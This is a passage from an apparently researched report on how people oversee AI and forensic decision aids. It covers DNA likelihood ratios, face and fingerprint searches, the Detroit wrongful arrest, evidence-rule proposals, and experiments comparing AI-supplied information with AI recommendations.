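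People changed wrong features more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Some of these changes may have been experiments, since the instructions invited people to see how the verdict would change. In both tasks, more than a third of the people who could change features never did. In the cost model's terms, d for a single wrong feature was at most a third, far below the 0.9 assumed for an easy measurement.

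Changing features led to better decisions about birds but not about emails. People got 88% of birds right when they had changed a feature and 79% when they had not. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Email features are partly a matter of opinion, and two of the researchers, labelling them independently, agreed on only 74%, compared with 90% for birds. There was also little accuracy to gain on emails, since using the dataset's feature labels instead of the system's own readings would have raised its accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%.

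The screens also left out part of what the verdict depended on. They showed each feature as a blue or grey box, but the system calculated its verdict from how strongly it had detected each feature. The instructions warned that the same boxes could lead to different verdicts. As with leakage, participants could therefore agree with every box without having checked the basis for the verdict.

Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues measured time, so how long it takes to check a feature remains unknown. Neither study included people who saw the features without the verdict. The email results show that features still help when the verdict is visible, but seeing the verdict may reduce the benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues describe earlier research in which people thought harder about an AI's explanations when they received no recommendation, either before or after their own first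 decision. A feature-based system would make this easy to test because it computes the features first. It could ask the user to confirm or correct all six features before showing the verdict.

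## What do forensic tools show about numbers, matches and error?

Forensic laboratories have long used machines that leave the conclusion to a person. DNA software reports a likelihood ratio, which compares two competing explanations of a sample. Fingerprint and face searches return a ranked list of people who might match. The person who draws the conclusion has a chance to catch the machine's errors.

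### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

People differ in how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats at each of some twenty places on the chromosomes, called loci. Each variant is an allele, labelled by its number of repeats, and everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. A laboratory instrument displays the alleles as peaks, whose height in relative fluorescent units (rfu) rises with the amount of DNA. When several people have touched the same object, their peaks overlap, and when there is very little DNA, some peaks disappear into the background noise. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) note in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* that interpreting such mixtures by hand becomes unreliable.

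Laboratories therefore use probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how well DNA from different combinations of people would explain the peaks. The most widely used programs are STRmix and TrueAllele, according to *When algorithms testify*.

Suppose a stain on a bag gives three peaks at one locus: allele 11 at 810 rfu, allele 13 at 790 and allele 15 at 400. (These figures are invented.) The analyst assumes two contributors, including the bag's owner, who has alleles 11 and 13. The program then tries different pairs of alleles for the other person and different proportions of DNA from each contributor. If the owner left 80% of the DNA and the other person has allele 15 twice, the peaks should be about 800, 800 and 400, which is very close to the observed peaks. If the other person has alleles 13 and 15, with the same split, the peaks should be about 800, 1,000 and 200, which is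 a poor fit.

After many such trials, the program gives each possible pair a weight. Say that the pair 15,15 gets 0.8, while 13,15 and 11,15 get 0.1 each. In the population, 1% of people have the first pair, 6% the second and 4% the third. If the suspect has 15,15, then:

likelihood ratio = 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.04) = 0.8 / 0.018 ≈ 44

The top line of the ratio measures how well the suspect's alleles explain the peaks, and the bottom line measures how well a random stranger's would on average. The peaks are about 44 times more probable if the suspect left the DNA than if a stranger did. A suspect with alleles 13 and 15 would get a ratio of only 5.6, and one without allele 15 would get a ratio near zero, which is evidence that the DNA came from someone else.

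The program does this for every locus and multiplies the results. A ratio of only 2 at each of 21 loci gives an overall ratio of about 2.1 million, so small differences in how a program treats each locus can make an enormous difference to the overall ratio.

### What the analyst can inspect

The analyst sees more than the final ratio, and can start by examining the number of contributors. Nobody has more than two alleles at a locus, so five genuine peaks at one locus mean at least three people. There may be more, because people often share alleles. Some small peaks are noise, which also makes the number uncertain. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, newer versions of STRmix can allow for uncertainty between two consecutive numbers of contributors, such as two and three.

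An analyst can also check the mixture proportions against the peaks. If the program reported that the two people in the example had left equal amounts of DNA, the analyst could see that the peaks didn't fit. This works well for catching gross failures but poorly for subtle ones, since an analyst can't tell an 80:20 split from a 75:25 split by eye.

Other checks test the calculation itself. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the software takes a long random walk through them, spending more time on those that fit well. Because the walk is random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. The Gelman–Rubin statistic measures whether several walks have settled in the same place. When Virginia's Department of Forensic Science validated TrueAllele, it checked whether repeat runs agreed within a factor of 100.

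Agreement between runs shows that the program has finished its calculation, but the calculation can still be wrong. If the analyst has assumed two contributors and there were three, every run can settle on the same wrong answer. An error in the code can have the same effect. In 2015 the developers of STRmix disclosed coding faults, and the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that one of them had affected likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases. An analyst looking at one of those ratios would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

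Outsiders could look for faults in STRmix's code, but it is proprietary. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* notes that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, has stressed that third-party review is important. Analysts can also run a second program on the same data. EuroForMix, whose code is public, matches STRmix to four significant figures on DNA from one person, and the two usually agree within a factor of ten on mixtures. The second program provides an independent check, but the analyst has a problem when the two disagree.

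### 24 or 1.2 million

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal drug case in California in which two DNA analysis programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave very different results for the same item. The defendant had asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, and a laboratory found a faint mixture of two people's DNA on each. Both programs' results favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for this hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population's allele frequencies were used.

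Thompson examined the results locus by locus and traced the gap to subtle differences in modelling, in the mixture proportions and in the threshold below which a program ignores a peak. TrueAllele also used what Thompson calls an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci. Small differences at each locus could produce the gap, because a ratio of 24 spread evenly over 21 loci is about 1.16 at each, and a ratio of 1.2 million is about 1.95.

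Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) replied in a published commentary that the amount of data explained the gap. (Mark Perlin works for Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele.) TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix, ignoring everything below 40 rfu, had used 24. They ran STRmix again with other thresholds:

| Smallest peak counted | Peaks used | Likelihood ratio favouring the defendant |
|---|---|---|
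| 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu (original analysis) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |

This is good evidence that the threshold mattered a great deal, and at 10 rfu STRmix comes close to TrueAllele. But Perlin and colleagues also conclude that more data yielded more information, which their figures only partly support. Adding the 16 smallest peaks reduced the ratio about sixfold. Some of those peaks may have been noise, or they may have been genuine and the 30.5 million too high, but the table doesn't show which.

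Perlin and colleagues stress that both programs' results favoured the defendant, but that may not be enough for a court. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant had handled the drugs and left DNA. A ratio of 24 in the defendant's favour would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, so a juror might still think it probable. A ratio of 1.2 million would reduce them to 1 in 12,000.

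The intermediate outputs let Thompson see where the programs diverged, which two verdicts of "excluded" alone could not have shown. They were still hard to read. Thompson discussed at length why TrueAllele had given zero probability to two pairs of alleles, but according to Perlin and colleagues the values were 0.00022 and 0.00018. If so, a specialist studying the case closely got these values wrong. The two sides needed months of expert work to argue about one item of evidence, and an ordinary laboratory can't do that much for every case.

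### Can anybody check the ratio itself?

A likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, unlike an outline of the heart, which a cardiologist can compare with the heart wall. The ratio depends on the DNA stain and on the question, including whether the alternative source is a stranger or the suspect's brother and how common each allele is in the chosen population.

Researchers can check calibration, meaning whether ratios of a given size are misleading as rarely as they should be. If a program works properly, a ratio of at least x should turn up for no more than one in x people who did not contribute. In the invented example, a stranger would reach 44 only by having the pair 15,15. One stranger in 100 has that pair, which is well within the limit of one in 44.

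Small ratios are easy to test in this way. For the California result, the corresponding claim is that a true contributor would get a ratio this unfavourable at most once in 1.2 million cases. Testing that directly would take millions of mixtures from known people. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a STRmix validation that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. Adamowicz and colleagues made over 280 mixtures and analysed them more than 2,600 times with different assumptions. These studies are large for the field, but assessing the most extreme ratios still requires a lot of extrapolation.

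Perlin and colleagues also give a false-negative rate of one in 222 million for the TrueAllele result. TrueAllele calculates such rates from its own distribution of likelihood ratios, so this rate is not an independent check.

Validation also shows a court how a program performs on test samples, which may not resemble the stain in question. Thompson wants laboratories to test programs on samples that come from known people and closely replicate the evidence. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology complained that the few studies of four- and five-person mixtures often used DNA from only a few sets of people, sometimes only one.

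Jurors are in an even weaker position, because they can't usefully inspect the peaks and may misread the number even when it is right. Suppose that, before the test, the suspect and 1,000 other people are equally likely to have left the DNA, and the ratio is 44. The odds that the suspect left it are then 44 to 1,000, a chance of about 4%. A juror who hears "44 times more probable" may easily take it to mean odds of 44 to 1, a chance of about 98%.

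Recipients of the likelihood ratio therefore mostly have to take this measurement on trust. Somebody also has to put it into words for the court, which *When algorithms testify* describes as the expert's job. Thompson argues that the usual wording for both programs is misleading. Perlin and colleagues defend their wording, saying that forensic scientists have long reported "match" statistics.

### Ranked lists of fingerprints and faces

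Fingerprint and face searches should be easier to check, because the examiner can put the two images side by side. A search compares one image with a database, scores each stored image for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones. The top candidate is only the most similar person in the database. If the culprit isn't in it, someone else will rank first, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close but wrong match.

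Some systems return no candidates below a certain score, but that threshold may be too low. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* reports an experiment with degraded police photographs and attributes the high rate of false matches to the developer's recommended threshold, which let through candidates even when the person pictured was not in the database.

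The order in which a fingerprint search system lists possible matches affects examiners' decisions. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues added 3,680 lists from such a system to the ordinary casework of 23 examiners. Each list had 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons, and the researchers varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded the match or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong print near the top of the list, and they sometimes did so even though the correct print was further down. They did not know which cases were part of the test, which makes this stronger evidence than most laboratory studies.

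Even without a ranking, people are bad at picking out a stranger's face. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used the Australian passport office's software to find the eight people who looked most like each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. They shuffled each list, and 36 students went through 300 lists each, saying whether the applicant was there and, if so, which photograph showed them.

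The students were right 45.1% of the time for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, though it would never have caught a fraud. The photographs of adults were almost ten years apart on average, but that gap doesn't fully explain the errors. White and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people got 30% wrong with ten good photographs taken only minutes apart.

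A second experiment tested 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work and had been in the job for an average of eight years. They did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent more of their time comparing faces, beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The group of specialists was small, and the passport office may have chosen people who were already good at comparing faces, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Half of the lists in the experiment contained a match, but matches are far rarer in real passport checks, and the experiment can't show how that difference affects people's accuracy.

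These results complicate the definition of a checkable output, because people can compare two photographs with little effort and without relying on the software, but they often miss the error. Official tests of face recognition used to overlook this problem because they measured how often the algorithm put the right person on the list and ignored what the user did next. White and colleagues estimate that the human step could halve the accuracy reported in such tests.

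Showing people an algorithm's judgement pulls their own towards it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label with an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person, which they believed came from a computer or from another human, while others saw no label. The labels shifted people's ratings by about the same amount whether they believed the decision came from a computer or a human. The cardiologists who stayed close to an outline without knowing who had drawn it may have been influenced in a similar way, so people are probably not deferring to machines in particular.

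Telling people to ignore the label doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment with an invented algorithm that was right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People did better with correct labels and worse with wrong ones, even when they had been told to disregard them. Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to see, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. This is unfortunate, because an algorithm's output most needs an independent check when the images are poor.

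Examiners can still benefit from the software. Modern systems are often much better than the average person at matching faces, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that they help users spot rare mismatched pairs, although they can also bias those users. But according to the same paper, the few existing studies of people and algorithms comparing pairs of faces together show results far from the ideal, in which each corrects the other's mistakes.

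### An arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a database with a blurry still from the shop's camera, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He had not been in the shop, and prosecutors dropped the case. Kashmir Hill reported this in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020).

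The state police had sent the result with a warning that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. The Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked him, but she had seen the thief only on video. The line-up therefore mostly repeated the search instead of checking it independently. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same video with six faces was quite likely to select him too.

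The police could have checked the match independently by asking Williams where he had been that day, looking for phone location data, or finding out whether he owned clothes like the thief's. Any of these checks might have contradicted the match, because none depended on what his face looked like. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence.

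Williams is Black, and *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found more false matches for people of colour than for white people in law enforcement images. The better algorithms have since become more accurate.

### Recording the evidence first

In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, over a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. A search had ranked him fourth on its list of possible matches, but the print belonged to someone else. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the fingerprint examiners noticed some real similarities and then began to see features in the crime-scene print that Mayfield's prints had suggested to them.

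Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and colleagues set out in 2015, is meant to prevent this. The examiner first studies the crime-scene trace alone and records its features, how clear each one is and how confident they are in it. They see the suspect's sample only after that. They may still revise the record within limits, but they must mark every revision as made later. A laboratory can likewise reveal a machine's ranking or score last.

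For DNA, this would mean fixing the threshold and the number of contributors before seeing the suspect's profile. In the California case, an analyst who could choose the threshold after seeing the results could have reported anything from 3.35 to 30.5 million and defended each figure on technical grounds.

Most of the evidence shows that the problem exists, rather than that the procedure fixes it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, had 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before and after they saw the print to compare it with. In 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match, they had added or removed features after seeing the second print. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the supposedly shared features after seeing the second print. Many of the other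 changes may have been improvements, since a clear print can draw attention to real details in a smudged one. A reviewer can use the record of changes to see which features to check, though it doesn't show which changes were mistakes.

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, asked 17 analysts to interpret a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them that another man had accused the suspect. The two original analysts, who knew about the accusation, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. The study covered only one case, and the 17 worked in a different laboratory from the original analysts, so different habits and standards may explain part of the difference.

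Neither study compared error rates with and without sequential unmasking. The main arguments for it are that it takes few resources and that information an examiner hasn't seen yet can't influence their notes. For the second reason, it is also relevant to the students with the space capsule, some of whom misread the instruments when the program's diagnosis was already on the screen.

The procedure has limits even if it works. The passport lists were in random order, and people still made errors on more than half of them. Hiding the machine's ranking removes a source of bias but also information that is often correct, so the examiner must be able to judge the pictures without it.

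### Glass boxes and error rates

In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that forensic software should be open to inspection from the start. They argue that interpretable "glass box" models can perform as well as opaque ones or better, partly because people can find mistakes in them, and that courts therefore don't have to choose between accurate software and software people can understand, contrary to common belief. Because a defendant's liberty is at stake, they would require the government to justify using an opaque system at all.

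Their argument is strongest where the inputs are named facts, such as a criminal record, and a short formula is enough. It is less clear that anyone can write a readable rule for recognising faces that would match the best neural networks. People who can read a program also can't always check its answer. Anyone can read EuroForMix's code, but a defence lawyer with the code and a likelihood ratio of 10,000 still can't tell whether the ratio should have been 1,000.

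The opposing view is that courts should care about how often a system is wrong, which good tests can establish even if nobody can follow its reasoning. This is partly right, since juries already hear from human experts who can't fully explain how they recognise a pattern. But an error rate has to come from testing the whole system, including its users, in conditions like those of the case. A face search's 90% success rate in a benchmark is little guide to how accurately a passport officer will choose from eight faces. An error rate also can't reveal that a particular analyst entered the wrong number of contributors, so somebody needs to see the intermediate steps to catch that mistake.

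US federal rulemakers have been unable to resolve much the same disagreement. Under rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. This covers a DNA analyst who testifies about a STRmix result, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output introduced without an expert, for example through an employee who only ran a face search. In August 2025 the committee responsible published for comment a proposed rule 707, which would have applied the same standards to such "machine-generated" evidence.

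*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) says that some commenters wanted courts always to require an expert, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note takes a position between the two groups. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and producing, for instance, validation studies with a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the other side has had enough information about the process and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

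The committee did not send this version out for comment. It planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rules instead, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Those rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and he would apply them to what an AI told them as well.

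Rule 707 would apply only to evidence at trial. Detroit police arrested Williams based on a search result that no judge had assessed for reliability. The California drug case ended in a plea bargain, so no jury had to choose between the two figures, 24 and 1.2 million.

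## Do people decide better with information alone or with advice?

Several teams have simulated an AI to compare how people decide with information and with advice. Simulation lets researchers control what the AI shows, when it shows it and how often it is wrong. They can therefore test both kinds of output on the same case, which a crime laboratory can't easily do. The teams' results conflict, partly because "information" meant something different in each experiment.

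### A flag or an instruction

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, but were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers assigned each man's race and religion at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another about a black man in the same situation.

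One group had no AI. The other four saw the output of a language model, either a fair version or one that suggested calling the police more often for black and Muslim men. Two of these groups saw recommendations ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). The other two saw a flag for risk of violence where the recommendation would have been police help, and no flag where it would have been medical help.

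Without AI, race and religion made no significant difference to whether participants called the police. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for black men as for white men, so a clinician who called the police on 30% of white men would call them on about 40% of black men. The odds were 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The corresponding odds ratios for non-experts were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of these differences was significant.

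The advantage of flags is less clear when we consider how much people followed them. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI suggested it. A value of 1 means the suggestion had no influence.

| | Fair AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
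| Non-experts, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Non-experts mostly ignored the flags, fair or biased. That protected them from the bias, but it would also have deprived them of any help from the fair flags. Clinicians followed the fair flags somewhat and ignored the biased ones, as a designer would hope. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased flags implied. But the margins of error around 1.57 and 0.87 overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. The experiment also measured bias, not accuracy, so it can't show whether ignoring a fair flag led to worse decisions.

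In both formats, the model classed a man as dangerous without showing why, and the screen presented this as either an instruction or a description. A participant who doubted the description had no more to examine than one who doubted the instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of framing, but almost no evidence about the effect of being able to check the model's output. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems also involve value judgements, and here somebody had to decide how much risk deserved a flag.

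### Advice that arrives late

Mastrianni and colleagues' study of simulated emergencies, mentioned earlier, seems to favour advice. Their 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, listened to spoken reports on 12 injured children. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no AI. In three others, a display listed each finding as participants heard it and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a recommendation on each treatment after the report, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

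This produced 816 usable decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI, a significant difference. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14), so these results don't establish that the recommendation made the difference. Participants also made only half as many decisions with information alone (204 against 408), so a real benefit from it would have been harder to detect.

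The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. Answers that participants settled on during the report were right 64% of the time in cases that later showed a recommendation, and 55% of the time in cases with information alone. The recommendation can't have improved these answers, because it hadn't appeared yet, and both displays had offered the same kind of information up to then. Part of the gap may come from the counting, since anyone who later changed a wrong answer dropped out of the group. The rest may be luck or a difference between the cases.

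Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, but in most of these they had answered before it arrived. They already had the right answer in 31 decisions, and switched to a wrong one in only two. In 12 other decisions they had not yet answered, and they got six of those wrong. The numbers are tiny, and people may have hesitated longer over harder cases, but the contrast suggests that answering early did much to protect participants from bad advice.

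Deciding early also made good advice less effective. In 66 decisions, participants saw a correct recommendation after they had already chosen wrongly, and they corrected only 15. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next patient before it appeared. The experiment therefore tested advice as a second opinion. One emergency physician valued this because a recommendation that differs from one's own plan "forces me to stop and think". It is still unknown how often the same clinicians would follow wrong advice if they saw it before deciding.

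### Committing to an answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) delayed an AI's advice for some participants. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement for the one highest in carbohydrate. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing a harmless one. Some people saw the advice at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

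On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its advice at once and 27% for people who faced one of the delays. The missing ingredient was in the photograph, so anyone could have caught the error by comparing the picture with the AI's list, but this information helped very little when people also saw a recommendation.

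Over all the questions, however, the delays made almost no difference. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with delayed advice and 56% with immediate advice. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with delayed advice. If those rates held for other systems, a delay would improve overall accuracy only for an AI that was wrong more than about one time in five. With a more accurate AI, a delay could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

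Cohen and colleagues found a similar reluctance in the visual-puzzle experiment mentioned earlier, where people first answered alone and got 37% right. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by only about 13 percentage points, although the screen listed the AI's accuracy as about 76%. The odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each additional point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale. Answering first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice.

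### Showing the calculation

An AI can also present its answer with the calculation behind it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people also saw how the model calculated that price. The simpler version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

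On ordinary apartments, people followed a simple, visible model no more closely than a complicated, hidden one. The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price, making it implausibly high. Seeing this calculation made people correct the price less, both in the first experiment and in a repeat with prices a tenth as high.

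Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload, meaning that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and seeing its workings then did no detectable harm. In the other, some people saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the model more, and again seeing the workings made no significant difference.

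Neither result is strong evidence for overload, though. If too many numbers were the problem, a model with eight visible weights should have done more harm than one with two. The researchers saw no strong sign of this on the unusual apartments, although the eight-weight display did lead to the worst estimates on ordinary ones. Two weights are also unlikely to overwhelm anyone. A visible calculation may instead make a price look justified, and the red message, an instruction to take the odd layout into account, could undo that. Making an estimate first would help under either explanation, because people would already have a figure of their own. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked people what they remembered about the apartment, as Manzey and colleagues did with the instrument readings in the space capsule.

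Designers may find the red message more useful than the theory behind it. The message drew attention to a fact the reader could confirm at a glance, one bedroom and three bathrooms, whereas the flag on the crisis calls didn't identify any specific detail.

### Leaving the last step to the person

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested AI explanations with and without a recommendation. They showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. In one experiment, a simulated AI gave the answer and a reason, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". In another, it gave only the reason.

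The researchers measured improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so going from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4. While the AI was helping, people improved by 0.34 when it gave the answer and the reason, and by 0.42 when it gave only the reason. People without AI help improved by 0.14 to 0.17. Separate experiments tested the two kinds of help, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.42 may mean little.

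The difference was clearer when people answered a new question about the same fact without help. Those who had seen only the reason improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14 for people who had only learned whether their own answers were right. Those who had seen both the answer and the reason improved by 0.21, about the same as the comparison group's 0.19. In a further experiment, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's answer and reason, and they did not learn more either. A replication also found the advantage for people who saw only the reason.

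Gajos and Mamykina take learning as a sign that people thought about what they read. Learning matters for oversight because someone who knows which foods contain fat can better judge the AI's next claim. But their AI was always right, so the study couldn't show whether people would catch a false reason. Anyone who looked for the avocado could also work out the answer from the reason, which makes it close to a recommendation that leaves the last step to the reader. And people who enjoy mental effort learned more from the reason than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26), so the value of giving a reason may depend on the overseer.

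An AI can also suggest what evidence to collect next. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that helps clinicians look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like Miller's evaluative AI, it supports the reasoning that comes before a diagnosis. It estimates a patient's risk over the next four hours and ranks laboratory tests by how much each would narrow the estimate. It fills in the missing test results with many plausible values and records how widely its prediction varies, then repeats this with one test's result held fixed. The more the variation shrinks, the higher that test ranks.

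In a trial on hospital records, the system had an AUC of 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% it selected. Suggesting a test is a recommendation, but following it yields a measurement that comes from the patient's blood, not from the AI. A poor suggestion also does less harm than a wrong treatment, since it usually leads only to an unnecessary test.

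The weakness lies in when the system asks. It requests tests only if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and it calculates uncertainty from the predicted risk p:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The system's uncertainty is greatest when the predicted risk, p, is 50% and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 100%. If the system wrongly gave a patient with sepsis a 1% risk, its uncertainty would be very low, and it would probably not request the test that could expose its mistake. The evaluation did not address this problem. Six clinicians, whom the researchers had also interviewed before designing the system, tried it on ten patients' records. They liked it, but the researchers did not measure whether it helped the clinicians catch errors.

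### Pilots and nurses

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and asked them where to land when they could not reach their destination. The pilots were in four groups of eight. The first group had a table of facts about nearby airports. The second had the table and up to three recommended airports. The third had no recommendations but saw hints throughout the flight, which marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red. The fourth had hints during normal flight and recommendations once something went wrong.

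In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't account for the other flights that would also head there.

| What pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and facts alone is statistically significant, and groups of eight are too small to show whether hints are safer than recommendations. The hints may also have done harm. The system added a judgment to the measured runway conditions by marking slightly wet runways in red. It marked Berlin's runways this way, though Berlin was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots who saw only the facts dismissed the wet runway as harmless. Many of the others agreed that it was harmless but still found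 the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

The pilots given only facts made the fewest such errors, but after an engine failure they took between 85 and 119 seconds longer on average than pilots with each of the other versions. Recommendations alone saved no more time than hints did. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots who had seen hints beforehand and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than those who received only the recommendation. The evidence for this difference is weaker, but it is plausible because many of the pilots who had seen hints had already picked Casablanca as their fallback, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan.

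Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report a much larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the set-up. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. The screen always showed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the AI added a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or nothing.

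In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% means they worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. For example, if they rated their concern three points higher for emergencies than for other patients without AI, a 120% fall would leave it 0.6 points lower for emergencies.

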